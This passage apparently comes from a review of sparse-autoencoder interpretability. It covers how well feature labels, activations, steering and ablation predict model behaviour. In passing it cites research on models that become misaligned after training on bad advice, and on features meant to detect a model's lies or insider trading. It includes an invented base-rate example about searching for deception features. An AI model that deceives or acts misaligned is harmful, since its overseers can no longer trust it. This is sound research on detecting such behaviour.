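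That post examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on explanatory and instructional writing and, in conversations, on the marker that opens the assistant's message. Raising it in the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. But the effect of raising a feature did not predict the effect of lowering it. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour when raised caused little bad behaviour when the researchers lowered them in the original model. OpenAI takes this to mean that these features protect against misalignment without causing it. Another possibility is that several features have the same effect, so lowering one changes little.

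The effect of steering a feature can also depend on the strength used. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose label described an AI's disclaimers about itself. Over a wider range of strengths, the same direction also produced a second coherent kind of text that the label didn't cover. The paper recommends steering at several strengths and in both directions before settling on a label.

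### Size, direction and consistency

How well a piece of evidence predicts an effect also depends on which aspect of the effect is being predicted. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M, covering 57 features. The feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the overall change in output probabilities. A strong correlation is expected, because ablating a more active feature subtracts a longer vector. An estimate that also accounted for which changes to the residual stream affect the output reached 0.997. Neither the activation nor this estimate shows which tokens become more likely and which become less likely. Gradient attribution had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size of the effect on one chosen output.

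These predictions are for a known context. Steering usually relies on the stronger assumption that a feature will have much the same effect in untested contexts. Hoang and colleagues ablated features in up to 64 contexts each and found that this seldom holds. They measured consistency by treating the logit changes in each context as a vector and averaging the cosine between pairs of vectors. The cosine is 1 if removing a feature lowers only the logit for "apple" in both contexts, and 0 if it lowers only "apple" in one and only "car" in the other.

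They first looked at features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 94%. But only three of the 239 features they selected across four tasks and three SAEs had effects that were consistently in one direction.

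For facts, only 25 of the 10,632 features that helped to represent which country a city is in, and were active in enough contexts, had a single consistent direction of effect. About 19% had effects that stayed mostly within a few directions, and the rest had no simple pattern. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs Hoang and colleagues chose, and they come from one layer of one model. Still, a label such as "France" would describe many of these features accurately without predicting what ablating them will do to a particular sentence.

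Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast such inconsistency from statistics that require no steering, for 300 features in each of four models. The forecasts beat those based on activation strength or frequency, but the best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles its neighbours'. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was the overall size of the feature's token scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of later features that steering disturbed. Features that Duan's method picked as clean steered more consistently than those it rejected in GPT-2 small (0.61 against 0.54, where 1 means the same direction of effect every time), but both groups scored about 0.2 in Llama.

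A feature that is easy to steer may also be less precise. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much they had to raise a feature before a model refused 10 percentage points more requests. Features with many close neighbours needed a smaller increase, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.22 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Khan and colleagues attribute this to pushing along one direction also pushing along its neighbours. If they are right, a feature could cause refusals easily because the features around it are about refusal. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that features with many close neighbours also changed more of the features in later layers.

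Steering with several features at once doesn't reliably cancel out these problems. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) steered with the top-ranked features from several selection methods, and no method kept improving as more features were added. Past some point, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Why a label search needs a base rate

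Most people look for a feature by typing a word into a search box. How many of the hits are right depends on both how accurate the labels are and how rare the wanted features are.

In an invented example, an SAE has a million features, 50 of which are about deception. A labelling model gives a label that mentions deception to 90% of those 50 and, wrongly, to 0.1% of the others.

| | Truly about deception | Not about deception |
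|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 50 | 999,950 |
| Label mentions deception | 45 | about 1,000 |
| Also pass a second test | 36 | about 50 |

The search returns about 1,045 features, of which only 45, or 4%, are right, even though the labelling model mislabelled just one in a thousand of the features that should not have matched. For half of the results to be right, that error rate would have to fall to about one in 22,000.

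The last row adds a steering test that 80% of the true features pass and 5% of the false ones pass by chance. This raises the share of correct hits to 42%. The second test only helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. A detection score on the same kinds of text could repeat the labelling model's mistake and let most of the false hits through. An ablation or steering test uses evidence that the labelling model was not given.

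The four deception-labelled features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found inactive during most of a model's lies were also inactive in selected examples of insider trading. Four features are too few to estimate the labels' error rate. But if the false-hit rate is anything like the invented one, a few failed features are very weak evidence about whether the model has others that track deception better.

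Dupre la Tour and Mossing started from behaviour and reduced some two million features to 100 before they read any names. The share of relevant features among those 100 was presumably far higher than in the whole SAE. They also plotted the typical effects of steering with random features, which gives the false-pass rate directly. A label search could use the same comparison. If 5% of random features pass a steering test, then about 50 of any 1,000 candidates will pass it by chance.

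### Matching the claim to the evidence

The claims in the table below need different evidence, and support for one of them is not support for the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Check that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Fires on X" | Activations across the feature's whole range, on texts with X and on near misses without it | Write new texts. The claim fails if X in other wordings or languages leaves the feature inactive, or if texts without X activate it. |
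| "Directly promotes token t" | A high score for t after the correct normalisation, and higher than t's usual score across other features | Remove the feature while holding the later layers' outputs fixed. The claim fails if t's logit doesn't fall relative to other tokens. |
| "Caused this output" | A large attribution on the actual prompt, for this output compared with a plausible alternative | Ablate the feature on that prompt. The claim fails if the output becomes no less likely than after ablating random features of similar activation, and removing likely substitutes as well makes no difference. |
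| "Is the model's concept of X" | Activation on X in many forms, and matching changes in several tasks that use X when someone raises, lowers or swaps the feature | Ablate the feature in new tasks and steer at several strengths. The claim fails if the model still uses X normally, or if unrelated behaviour changes just as much. |
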